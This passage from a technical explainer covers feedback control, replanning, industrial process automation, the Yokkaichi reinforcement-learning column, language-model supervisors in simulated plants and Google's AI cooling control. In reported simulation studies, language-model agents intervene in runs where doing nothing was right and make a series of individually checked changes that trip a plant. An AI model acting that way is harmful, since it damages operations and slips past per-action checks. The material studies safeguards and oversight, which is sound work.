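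The proof treats a feedback controller as a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each possible reading. The reading narrows the range of possible states, which accounts for the term I. The controller then applies a fixed action to that narrower range, and a fixed action can't reduce entropy by more than the best open-loop action.

A controller can easily waste the information it has. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, a controller subtracts a noisy reading from the deviation. If the sensor noise is as large as the typical deviation, subtracting the whole reading replaces the deviation with the noise, and nothing improves. If the controller subtracts half the reading, it uses all of the half bit of information the reading contains. A plant with poor sensors may therefore gain more from a better calculation than from more frequent readings. The bound doesn't convert directly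 into money, though, because settling a trivial question about product purity can take as many bits as finding out whether a reactor is about to boil over.

A system that runs away also has a minimum rate of measurement, below which no controller can keep the deviation bounded. With a = 1.1, the range of possible deviations widens by a factor of 1.1 at each step, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve it. Since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95, one such answer every seven steps is just enough. The exact minimum is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits a step. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) traces the history of this result and notes that a system with several unstable parts needs the sum of their separate rates. Stable parts need no measurement to stay bounded. These results apply to linear systems, like the one in the worked example. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic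 Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasizes that in nonlinear systems, holding the system near a point and bringing it back from far away are fundamentally different problems, so one threshold may not cover both.

Merely keeping a system bounded is a low standard. Kostina and Hassibi also give the least information that any controller needs in order to reach a chosen cost b. For the worked example, their formula becomes

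bits per step = ½·log₂( a²·b / (b − 1) ).

With a = 0.9, a cost of 5.26 requires no information, because that is the cost of doing nothing. A cost of 2.34 requires 0.25 bits per step, and a cost of 1.1 requires 1.6. Reaching exactly 1 would require an infinite rate, so the last improvements require by far the most information.

The plan renewed every five steps also has a cost of 2.34, even though it starts from an exact reading, which contains far more than the 1.25 bits that five steps would require at the minimum rate. The plan has plenty of information, but that information is old. If a split loses a lot of value, a better sensor probably won't fix it, but passing on a rough reading promptly might.

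### Replanning from fresh data

If the AI works out the best plan from its current information, begins to carry it out, takes new measurements and then renews the plan in the same way, the expected cost is no higher than that of the best fixed plan. Early and Early (1973) proved this in *Performance of the a priori stochastic-optimal feedback control law*, after other researchers had observed it only in examples. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives the modern statement and refers to the proof in Dimitri Bertsekas's textbook on dynamic programming.

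At each renewal, the AI can keep the rest of the old plan, and it switches only if another plan has a lower expected cost given the new measurements. Each renewal therefore leaves the expected cost the same or lower, and so does a series of renewals.

According to the lecture notes, the guarantee of doing no worse than a fixed plan is weak, because a fixed plan is often very bad when there are disturbances. The guarantee also depends on the AI having the right model. In the worked example with the bigger valve, a plan renewed every five steps has a penalty score of 7.85, worse than the 5.26 for a fixed plan that does nothing. The retained share is then about minus 61 per cent, and the family or plant would be better off ignoring the AI's fresh plans.

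The AI must also account for uncertainty. A common shortcut, one form of certainty-equivalent control, replaces each unknown future disturbance with its average and plans as if that value were certain. According to the lecture notes, this can do worse than the best fixed plan. Suppose a plant's operators must choose each morning how much steam to raise, before they know whether demand will be 0 or 10 units. The two are equally likely, an unused unit costs £1 and a missing unit costs £10. An AI that plans for the average raises 5 units, which costs the plant £5 on days with no demand and £50 on the other days, or £27.50 on average. A fixed plan to raise 10 units every day costs £5 on average. Replanning every morning doesn't help the AI, because it makes the same mistake each time.

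*A comparison of control strategies applied to a pricing problem in retail* (2017) shows the same difference in a less artificial case. A retailer that recalculated its price using the whole range of possible demand earned profits about ten times closer to the optimum than one that used a single estimate, but its method took much more computing.

The shortcut works very well when disturbances are small. In *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control*, Mohamed, Chakravorty and colleagues show that if a planner ignores the disturbances but recalculates from the current state at every step, its cost differs from the true optimum by an amount of order ε⁴, where ε is the size of the noise. Halving the noise would cut a gap of that order by a factor of 16. But daily or weekly deliverables allow replanning far less often than the result assumes.

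*On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a way to replan less often. The planner delivers a sequence of actions with a simple correction rule, which adjusts each action in proportion to the current deviation from the plan. It makes a new plan only when the deviation becomes large. When the noise is small, this method is also within order ε⁴ of the optimum. In a split job, the AI could deliver a plan and a small finished controller in one package, then deliver another when a measurement at the plant crosses an agreed limit, so a quiet month might require no new package.

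### When the controller has to experiment

All these estimates need a model, and ordinary operating records may not provide one. Suppose the plant in the worked example has run for a year under the rule u = −0.9x. In its records, each deviation is unrelated to the one before. This would happen if a = 0.9 and the action had its assumed strength, but also if a = 1.8 and the action were twice as strong, since 1.8 − 2 × 0.9 = 0. The records can't distinguish these two cases, so they can't be used to estimate what feedback is worth. If the controller were switched off, the mean squared deviation would rise to 5.26 in the first case, while in the second, deviations would grow by 80 per cent at each step.

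Switching the plant to u = −0.56x for a while would show which case applies, because the correlation between successive deviations would be 0.34 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. A hundred steps would usually be enough to tell them apart. In the first case, the experiment adds 0.13 to the cost of each step, or 13 in all, which is about the value of three steps of feedback. Experiments in real plants are seldom this easy. Bitmead says that informative data are in many circumstances "both rare and grueling to generate", and that the time and resources must be weighed against the possible benefit.

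Such experiments are a form of probing, and a controller that weighs what it will learn against the immediate loss of performance performs dual control. The alternative, certainty-equivalent control in its more general form, is to estimate the state and then act as if the estimate were exactly right. Derpich and Yüksel (2022) explain in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that this approach is optimal in the classical problem with a linear system, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The actions in that problem don't affect how accurate the readings are, so a controller with the right model gains nothing by probing.

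If actions affect how much the controller later knows, the problem has a dual effect. In 1974, Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty-equivalent control is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found that the "only if" half was wrong. In their counterexample, the action affects later uncertainty, but the certainty-equivalent action is also the best one for learning. A dual effect therefore doesn't by itself show that the controller should act differently.

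Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, work out when probing pays in one such problem. The state changes almost as in the worked example:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise, with A between −1 and 1.

The cost includes the size of the action as well as the deviation. The controller can't see x directly, and after each action it gets a reading

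y(t) = C·u(t)·x(t) + measurement noise.

The action multiplies the signal, so a large action gives a clear reading, while the reading is pure noise if no action is taken. Similarly, a mechanic might be able to judge an engine only while pressing the accelerator.

A certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck here. If its estimate of x is close to zero, it takes almost no action, so the next reading contains almost no information and the estimate stays near zero. Meanwhile, the true deviation varies as widely as it would with no control. If the estimate starts at exactly zero, the controller never acts and never learns, so it performs the same as the best fixed plan.

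Whether it escapes depends largely on a number q that Maynard-Zhang and colleagues call the information strength:

q = A²K²C²Σ² / σ².

K is how strongly the controller responds to an estimated deviation, Σ is the variance of x without feedback, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. When the estimate is small and uncertainty is high, one step multiplies the mean square of the estimate by about D² + q, where D is the fraction of a known deviation that remains after the controller acts. The D² term comes from the correction shrinking the estimate, and q comes from new information moving the estimate away from zero. If D² + q is less than 1, the estimates shrink toward zero, and so do the informative actions.

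Maynard-Zhang and colleagues examine how the total saving over the best fixed plan changes as the run gets longer. A bounded saving never exceeds a fixed total, so its average per step approaches zero, while a steady saving grows in proportion to time. They prove results for four thresholds of q. For the system they simulated (A = 0.8, with most other quantities equal to 1), their formulas give thresholds of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.89 and 3.45.

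| Information strength q | Best possible controller | Certainty-equivalent controller |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Bounded saving | Bounded saving |
| 0.08 to 0.22 | The theorems leave this open | Bounded saving |
| 0.22 to 0.89 | Steady saving | Bounded saving |
| 0.89 to 3.45 | Steady saving | The theorems leave this open |
| Above 3.45 | Steady saving | Steady saving, unless the estimate starts at zero |

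When q is very low, the readings are so poor that a fixed plan loses very little by ignoring them. The retained share then has little meaning, because *open* and *closed* are nearly equal. When q is between 0.22 and 0.89, feedback is worth having, but the certainty-equivalent controller's retained share approaches zero as the run gets longer, even though the controller receives a new reading at every step.

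The proof for the middle range uses a simple probing controller. It normally takes the certainty-equivalent action, but adds a small fixed push when its estimate is near zero, its uncertainty is near the maximum and it hasn't probed recently. The push causes some loss, but it produces a useful reading and moves the estimate away from zero, so the next few ordinary actions are informative too. The simulations used 2,000 runs per controller, with pushes of size 0.25 at least five steps apart. At q = 0.5, the probing controller's saving grew steadily while the certainty-equivalent controller's levelled off. At q = 4, both grew. At very low q, the loss from the pushes exceeded the gain from the information. A simulation with three variables showed the same pattern, although the theorems cover only one variable.

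This matters for renewed plans because, in this model, an AI that replans at every step without considering what it might learn is a certainty-equivalent controller. Until the next reading arrives, an action changes the expected deviation but not the uncertainty around it, so the best plan from the current estimate always starts with the certainty-equivalent action. Replanning is still guaranteed to do no worse than the best fixed plan, but in the middle range of q it does hardly any better.

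The model is a special case, since most thermometers work whether or not anyone changes the heating. A practical test is whether the measurements would reveal an important quantity if the plan never changed. For the family with the heat pump, they would reveal the outdoor temperature. But suppose the AI's first schedule keeps the house at 20 degrees all night, because the AI believes that reheating the house in the morning would cost more than letting it cool would save. The readings then contain little evidence about how fast the house cools when the heating is off, and the AI may repeat the same schedule every day without testing its belief.

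A renewed plan can include the missing experiment. One morning, the AI might schedule the heating to be turned down from midnight to four and the temperatures to be recorded, so that the next day's plan can use them. Experience with A/B testing suggests that a few rounds may be enough. But if the family asks only for the cheapest comfortable schedule for tomorrow, the AI has no reason to include a colder night whose results would help next month. Either the family has to ask for the experiment, or the AI's objective has to extend beyond the schedule it is delivering.

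## Industrial process control

Refineries and chemical plants divided up the work of control decades before anyone proposed doing so to make AI safer. A large plant usually has five layers. Targets pass from planning to real-time optimisation, then to model predictive control, and then to the basic loops that move the valves. The fifth layer, safety trips, acts independently of the other four.

| Layer | Typical time scale | What it does | Usual form of split | Main cost |
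|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | A second or so | Shut down equipment at a hard limit | Finished controller | Lost production after each trip |
| PID loops | Seconds | Hold one flow, level or temperature at its setpoint | Finished controller | Tuning goes out of date |
| Model predictive control | Minutes | Coordinates many setpoints close to the plant's limits | Finished controller that renews its own plan | The model goes out of date |
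| Real-time optimisation | Hours | Chooses the most profitable setpoints | Renewed plan, or advice to operators | Setpoints age, or operators ignore them |
| Planning | Days or weeks | Chooses feeds, products and production rates | Renewed plan that people approve | Feeds and prices change before the next plan |

A safety trip closes a valve or stops a pump when a measurement such as reactor pressure passes a fixed limit. It has its own sensors and logic, so it still works if the ordinary controls fail. Engineers write and test the logic beforehand, and no other layer may override it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that faults which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, because an operator has no time to work out what is happening. However, a trip that follows a simple fixed rule stops production every time it acts. For a simulated plant making four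 tonnes of acetone an hour, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) assumes that each stop costs $20,000 in shutdown and restart charges, on top of lost sales.

### PID control

Most loops in a plant use PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Each loop follows one measurement and usually moves one valve. If e is the setpoint minus the measurement, then

valve opening = usual opening + P·e + I·(sum of e over time) + D·(rate of change of e),

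where P, I and D are numbers that an engineer chooses when tuning the loop.

Suppose a steam valve that is 50 per cent open normally keeps a column at 80 degrees, and each extra 1 per cent of opening adds half a degree. If colder feed arrives and the valve stays at 50 per cent, the column settles at 74 degrees. If the controller's P is 4 and its other two terms are zero, the column settles at 78 instead. The controller responds to the remaining two-degree gap by opening the valve to 58 per cent, which adds four degrees, and the valve then stays there.

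The integral term closes that gap. It grows as long as the column is too cold, so the valve keeps opening until it reaches 62 per cent and the column is back at 80. The derivative term responds to how fast the temperature is changing. It opens the valve early when the temperature is falling fast, and holds the valve back as the temperature climbs towards the setpoint, which reduces overshoot.

A PID loop is among the simplest finished controllers. It needs no forecast or model of the plant, but its tuning can go out of date without anyone noticing. According to studies cited in Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006), 40 to 80 per cent of the basic loops in a plant could be significantly improved.

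### Model predictive control in a plant

More steam in a column changes its pressure, its level and the purity of its product, so separate PID loops can work against each other. Model predictive control, which ran a single heat pump in the Indiana house, can coordinate dozens of loops in a plant. Engineers typically build its model by moving one setpoint at a time and recording how every measurement responds.

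Suppose a product has to be at least 90 per cent pure and is now at 92. Steam is expensive, but in the controller's model, each tonne an hour cut from steam use lowers purity by 0.4 points. Weaker feed is on its way, so the controller predicts that purity will fall to 91.2 per cent if it does nothing. It then calculates the cheapest moves that keep all the measurements within their limits. Keeping a margin of 0.4 points above the minimum lets purity fall another 0.8 points, so the controller plans to cut steam by two tonnes an hour over several small moves. It sends only the first move to the steam loop, as a new setpoint. If the next purity reading is 0.4 points lower than predicted, the controller lowers its later predictions by the same amount and reduces the total cut to one tonne an hour.

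Much of the financial benefit of better control comes from running closer to the purity limit. If purity swings by 1.5 points under manual control, operators have to aim for 91.5 to stay above 90. A controller that reduces the swings to 0.4 points lets them aim for 90.4, which saves the steam needed for the extra purity.

The controller renews its plan every few minutes, but its model stays as the engineers left it, so the losses from this split build up after delivery. *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that these controllers and the optimisers above them commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. It estimates that a quarter of model predictive controllers fail within months, and that another 40 per cent fail within about three years when nobody monitors them and support is inadequate. These are rough industry figures from 2006, in an article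 that recommends monitoring software. Even so, a controller that loses half its value in three years may lose more through neglect than it would have through a slow approval process.

Real-time optimisation uses a larger model and current prices to choose new setpoints every few hours. Some plants send the setpoints directly to the model predictive controller, and others show them to operators. For example, *AI-Based Real-Time Site-Wide Optimization for Process Manufacturing* (2022) describes a program that recommends setpoints across an oil-producing plant. Planning is slower still, and people can stay in charge of it because their approval takes up little of each planning cycle.

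### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

None of these methods had worked for one job at a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves affected both the liquid level in the column and its use of waste heat, which reduced the need for fresh steam. Variations in the level could harm the product, and rain or snow could disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

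The plant had tried and failed to automate the valves with its existing controls, including advanced process control (the industry's name for model predictive control and related methods). Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the AI, sponsored that coverage.

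The project began in August 2020 (Yokogawa, 2022). The AI was a reinforcement-learning program, so it learned by trial and error which actions earned a high score. It practised on a simulator of the plant. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that such a program can produce a robust controller in 30 learning trials. Engineers then checked the controller against past records and live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.

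For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the accepted values into the control system. After that, the controller moved the valves directly. It worked within fixed limits, the existing alarms and safety trips stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

The first run under direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator took over, and all of the product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

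The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 degrees. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The controller keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of the target, and the company hopes to narrow that to 2 per cent.

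Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with what the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The saving therefore applies to this column, not the whole plant. The figure comes from the companies, whose announcement mentions no adjustment for weather, feed or production rate. The comparison also doesn't show how much a newly designed model predictive controller would have saved.

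The AI learned away from the plant and delivered a finished controller. The accounts describe later changes as new versions, not as learning on the live column. The case suggests that a plant can gain a lot from feedback while keeping the learning program out of the control loop, at least for a job with two valves and a good simulator.

The companies' accounts differ on how well the controller worked after changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's other account, a new, more stable version came into use in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, some of the controller's apparent robustness came from redesign.

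The published accounts compare only manual and direct control, not the six months of advice, when operators entered the AI's values on the same column. A steam figure for those months would give some idea of how much of the saving remains when a person carries out each action. Plant staff say that a human can't operate two valves at the same time, which suggests that direct control had some advantage. But people had previously acted only every 15 minutes, and typing in two numbers takes much less time than that.

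### Advice compared with direct control

There seems to be no clean comparison from any other plant either, only less direct evidence. A clean comparison would require running the same optimiser in both modes and measuring the share of recommendations operators carried out, how long they took to do so, and how much benefit the plant lost.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a survey by EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. It covers software for adjusting coal-fired boilers so that they burn fuel more efficiently and emit less nitrogen oxide. Of the 280 to 300 units that had installed the software, an estimated 100 to 130 were still using it, and in all of them it changed the settings directly. In about 65 of the abandoned installations, the software had never changed the settings directly.

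Those 65 installations are weaker evidence against advisory mode than they appear, because they all used software from one vendor and fell out of use when that vendor ceased to exist. They also make up well under half of the abandoned systems. Other plants abandoned their systems because they had fitted new pollution controls, because recalibration seemed too expensive, or because staff feared for their jobs. Direct control may help an optimiser survive, but a plant that values its optimiser is also more likely to pay for direct control.

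Some practitioners are firmer, such as the process-control specialist who says in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* that advisory optimisers "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". This is a professional judgement without figures, but it is plausible. Each recommendation may save only a little steam, the operator has alarms to deal with, and nothing obvious happens if the operator ignores the advice.

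Advice is also hard to score, because recommendations that nobody carries out leave no record of how the process would have responded. The usual measures of control error therefore don't apply. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) instead uses a process capability index to compare a predictive controller's recommendations with the historical operation of an industrial conditioning process. The index is the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations, and a value above 1.33 usually counts as good. Historical control of moisture scored well below 1, and the predicted improvement with the controller was substantial. But that prediction depends on the controller's model being right, which a live trial would test.

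An advisory trial may reveal little even when people use the advice, as a recent refinery pilot shows. TotalEnergies tested Honeywell AI tools on a coker, a unit that breaks down heavy oil, at Port Arthur in Texas. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that one tool predicted drops in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. Operators acted on at least two alerts, but the article doesn't give the total number of alerts, which is needed to work out the share they acted on, or any savings. TotalEnergies dropped another tool, which predicted when drums would fill. It was 75 per cent accurate, but the decision to switch drums depended on conditions its model didn't include.

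To measure how much of the benefit of direct control advisory mode retains, a plant could alternate weeks of the two and compare steam use per tonne of product. For each recommendation, it would need to log the recommended value, the value the operator entered and the time between them.

### Language models as supervisors

Operators also have to decide what to do when a pump fails or a sensor starts giving false readings. Researchers have begun to test language models on this part of the job, mostly in simulation. *LLMs and Agents for Process Industries*, a workshop at the IFAC World Congress in August 2026, called the results so far "intriguing but preliminary".

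Vyas and Mercangöz gave language-model agents 20 fault scenarios in their simulated acetone plant. The agents could change setpoints and start standby pumps, but they could not bypass the safety trips. With no intervention, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on the agents' proposals, three of the four models reduced this to between five and eight, depending on the model and the type of check. Because the baseline is no intervention, these results don't show whether the agents did better than a human operator would have.

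The simulations also show how much time an operator would have to respond in advisory mode. When nobody responded, the plant stopped about seven minutes after the failure of the pump that returns condensed liquid to the column. When a pressure sensor read too low, the plant took more than three hours to stop. An operator who needed ten minutes to read and approve a recommendation would be too late for the pump failure but could still act on the faulty sensor.

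The type of check mattered most for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no checks on its proposals, seven with fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, and 15 when it judged its own proposals. With only 20 scenarios, the difference between 13 and 15 could be chance, but the self-review didn't help.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) used a tougher comparison. It compared language models supervising the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, with complete conventional control under the same disturbances. The models started with only the basic control loops, and with those loops alone the plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs. The models could adjust setpoints, switch on the more advanced loops or follow approved procedures, and they had access to a perfect simulator.

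Four model configurations tripped the plant in only 3 of 156 runs, a large improvement on the basic loops. But complete conventional control never tripped the plant, and it produced an average of 1,123 cubic metres of product per run, compared with 987 to 1,058 for the models. The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing. Their advantage was in diagnosis, where the main model's final diagnosis was correct in two-thirds of runs, compared with 8 per cent for a simple table of alarm rules.

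All three trips involved actions that had passed the automatic checks. In one, the plant would have recovered by itself from a varying feed, but the model GLM-5.2 made five changes in under six hours. The checker tested each change separately, over the following six hours, and accepted all five. Together the changes made the liquid levels swing, and one vessel drained to its safety limit about seven hours after the last change. A person who approves recommendations one at a time could make the same mistake.

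Limits on the total amount of change might help with this. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model assistant on a real air-drying plant. Software there limits each automated setpoint change and the total change per hour, and enforces a wait between changes. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the language model only observes and conventional code makes the safety-critical decisions.

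The result also depends on what the AI is shown. In Alhazmi's first design, the summary for the model listed the target and actual product grades separately. In one scenario the model took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When the summary also gave the difference between the two grades, the error fell to 0.2 points with the same model and instructions. Anyone who splits a job this way has to design the AI's input as carefully as the checks on its output.

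Neither study used the strongest models available by late 2026, and newer ones may intervene less often. Companies are also moving towards using AI in live plants. In January 2026, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) announced that the petrochemical company Borouge had completed a proof of concept for AI-run operations at Ruwais in the United Arab Emirates, as a step towards an AI-driven control room.

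### How the split fails over time

A setpoint becomes outdated when conditions change after the optimiser has run. For example, demand may fall at a plant that could previously sell everything it made, so that cutting costs matters more than raising output. If nobody updates the optimiser, the controller will keep pushing production towards limits that no longer matter. Two signs of an outdated setpoint are that operators on every shift override it and that it was set before the last change in feed or prices.

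Dirt in a heat exchanger can cause model drift. The same amount of steam delivers less heat, so the controller underestimates how much steam is needed, and its predictions tend to miss in the same direction day after day. The temperature may still look normal because, as Bainbridge pointed out, automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further. Engineers therefore need to watch valve positions as well as temperatures. A steam valve that gradually opens from 50 to 90 per cent over a month is a warning even if the column stays at its setpoint.

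Operators who distrust a controller switch it to manual. Surveys cited by Oil & Gas Journal found that advanced controllers were running 77 to 86 per cent of the time. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* describes a plant where each operator switched between automatic and manual about 65 times a day, compared with an average of about 40 at similar plants. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from turning the automation off.

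The controller can have a high running time and still do little, because operators can leave it on but narrow its limits until it has almost no room to act. If they allow the steam flow to vary only between 9.9 and 10.1 tonnes an hour, the controller counts as running but can save very little. A plant should record the width of the limits along with the hours in service.

The loss of operator skill is harder to detect, because it may not show until the automation fails. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the practice people need to step in. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but after months of watching a screen, the same operator may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who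 suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time.

Watching the automation isn't a good substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still if the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. The Yokkaichi operators had this difficulty when the AI made valve movements they would never have thought of. They could see whether the liquid level stayed within its limits but had no independent way to judge each movement.

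In advisory mode, a person still operates the controls but gets less practice in deciding what to do. Bainbridge expected people following advice to react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. She also argued that if the operator only copies numbers from one screen to another, the computer might as well send them directly, since a direct connection would be more reliable.

Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023) describes an experiment that measured the loss of skill. James Henry of Lamar University trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a type of distillation column. After one week with advanced process control switched on, they had lost about 10 per cent of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 per cent to 30, and it stayed there when the automation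 ran longer. The account comes from Dave Strobhar, whose Center for Operator Performance commissioned the study. Strobhar expects professional operators to show the same pattern, though not the same numbers. People with years of experience may well forget more slowly than students with three weeks of training.

This matters for the Yokkaichi plant's fallback. Staff there say they can stop the AI and go back to normal operation if something goes wrong. For this column, normal operation used to mean adjusting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. After four years of automation, some operators may have little recent practice at it. Timed takeovers on a simulator would show whether they can still do it.

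Some plants turn advanced control off for a week at a time so operators can practise, but they lose its benefit for that week. Strobhar suggests that an hour in a shift might work better, although in 2023 no data showed how much practice was enough.

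## Data-centre cooling

Google first had an AI recommend cooling settings to its data-centre operators, and later let the AI apply the settings itself. This is closer to a comparison of advice with direct control than the chemical plants provide.

### What there is to decide

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In many data centres, chilled water carries that heat to a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator. The chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water, and pumps take this water to a cooling tower outside, where fans blow air through it and some of it evaporates. When the weather is cold enough, the plant can switch off the chillers' compressors and cool the water with the towers alone, which is known as free cooling.

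Large commercial buildings use the same equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) lists 12 settings for one plant with three chillers. These settings include how many chillers, towers and pumps to run, how cold each chiller should make its water, how cold the water from the towers should be, and how much water to pump. Simpler controllers then hold each setpoint, for example by changing fan speeds. Even with only four choices for each continuous setting, there are about 10 million combinations.

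The best number of chillers to run depends on the cooling load. Luo and colleagues found that, in similar weather, two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 700 kilowatts of cooling, but less when it needed 2,800.

The best balance between cooling towers and chillers depends on the weather. Chillers use less power when the towers supply colder water, but the tower fans must run faster to produce it, and fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed. Suppose the fans use 20 kilowatts at 80 per cent speed and 40 at full speed. On a dry evening, running them at full speed might cool the water by another three degrees and cut chiller power by 30 kilowatts. On a humid afternoon, less water evaporates, so the same extra 20 kilowatts of fan power might cool the water by only one degree and cut chiller power by 10 kilowatts.

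Most plants handle these choices with fixed rules that engineers write from physics and experience. The rules respond to current temperatures and loads, so they are already a finished controller, though usually a crude one. An AI that uses less energy than these rules has improved on existing feedback, not on an open-loop plan.

### Google's change from advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the earlier system, which used neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a PUE of 1.1 means that cooling and other overheads add 10 per cent to the computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would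 stay within limits.

On a typical test day at a live data centre, PUE fell sharply when the team turned the recommendations on and rose again when it turned them off. Evans and Gao report a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, which reduced the total overhead by 15 per cent. The two figures are consistent if cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead.

In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that operators no longer had to carry out the AI's recommendations. Every five minutes, the new system reads the sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends the best permitted combination to the data centre, where the local control system checks it and carries it out. The plants used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than their historical baseline when direct control began, and about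 30 per cent less nine months later.

The 40 per cent saving from the advisory system and the 30 per cent saving from direct control aren't comparable, so the lower figure doesn't show that the change reduced the saving. The 40 per cent came from switching the system on and off at one site, while the 30 per cent is a long-run average against past performance at several. Google also deliberately limited the direct system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

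The choice of baseline could determine whether AI control appears to use less energy than AI recommendations. If cooling took 100 units of energy before any AI and 60 with the recommendations, a 30 per cent saving on the original 100 would leave 70, which is more than with the recommendations. If the baseline was instead the 60 units used when operators were following recommendations, the same saving would leave 42. Gamble and Gao call it the baseline before AI control, which could mean either.

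The rise from 12 to 30 per cent is also hard to interpret. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But some of the improvement may have come from the season. Their graph starts in September 2017, so the first months of direct control included a winter, and one operator noted that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water.

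Gamble and Gao say the change was made because operators found the recommendations useful but said that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They don't say that relying on advice was losing savings. At one recommendation every five minutes, operators would receive 288 a day, and checking and entering them at two minutes each would take almost 10 hours.

Making a new plan every hour would take only 48 minutes of work a day and might lose little of the value of five-minute feedback. By the earlier formula for renewed plans, hourly plans would keep about 90 per cent of that value if 99 per cent of any change in conditions persisted from one reading to the next, but only about 40 per cent if 90 per cent persisted. The higher estimate is probably closer, because weather usually changes over hours and Luo and colleagues describe cooling demand in Google's data centres as relatively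 stable. The larger risk is that busy operators would stop following hourly advice.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for direct control:

- The system estimates the uncertainty of each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Software in the cloud checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again.
- The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication.
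- Monitoring software watches continuously for breaches of the safety limits.
- A breach automatically returns the plant to a neutral state.
- Changeovers are gradual, to avoid sudden shocks to the equipment.
- The old rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

If the AI fails, an ordinary automatic controller takes over under the backup rules. This fallback is safer than the one at Yokkaichi because it doesn't depend on operators who may be out of practice.

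### The trials at two commercial sites

Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane adapted the approach for commercial buildings. They tested it first on a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings, then on a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These were trials of direct control, because once an operator had switched on AI control, the building's system automatically carried out the program's outputs, which Luo and colleagues call "recommendations".

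Each trial lasted about three months, between the warm and cool seasons. The AI and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover so that conditions left by one controller wouldn't affect the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads.

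Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes. The program used disagreement between the networks as a safety margin. For example, if water had to stay below 45°F and the networks predicted an average of 44.5°F with a spread of 0.7°F, the program would reject the combination because the sum, 45.2°F, exceeds the limit.

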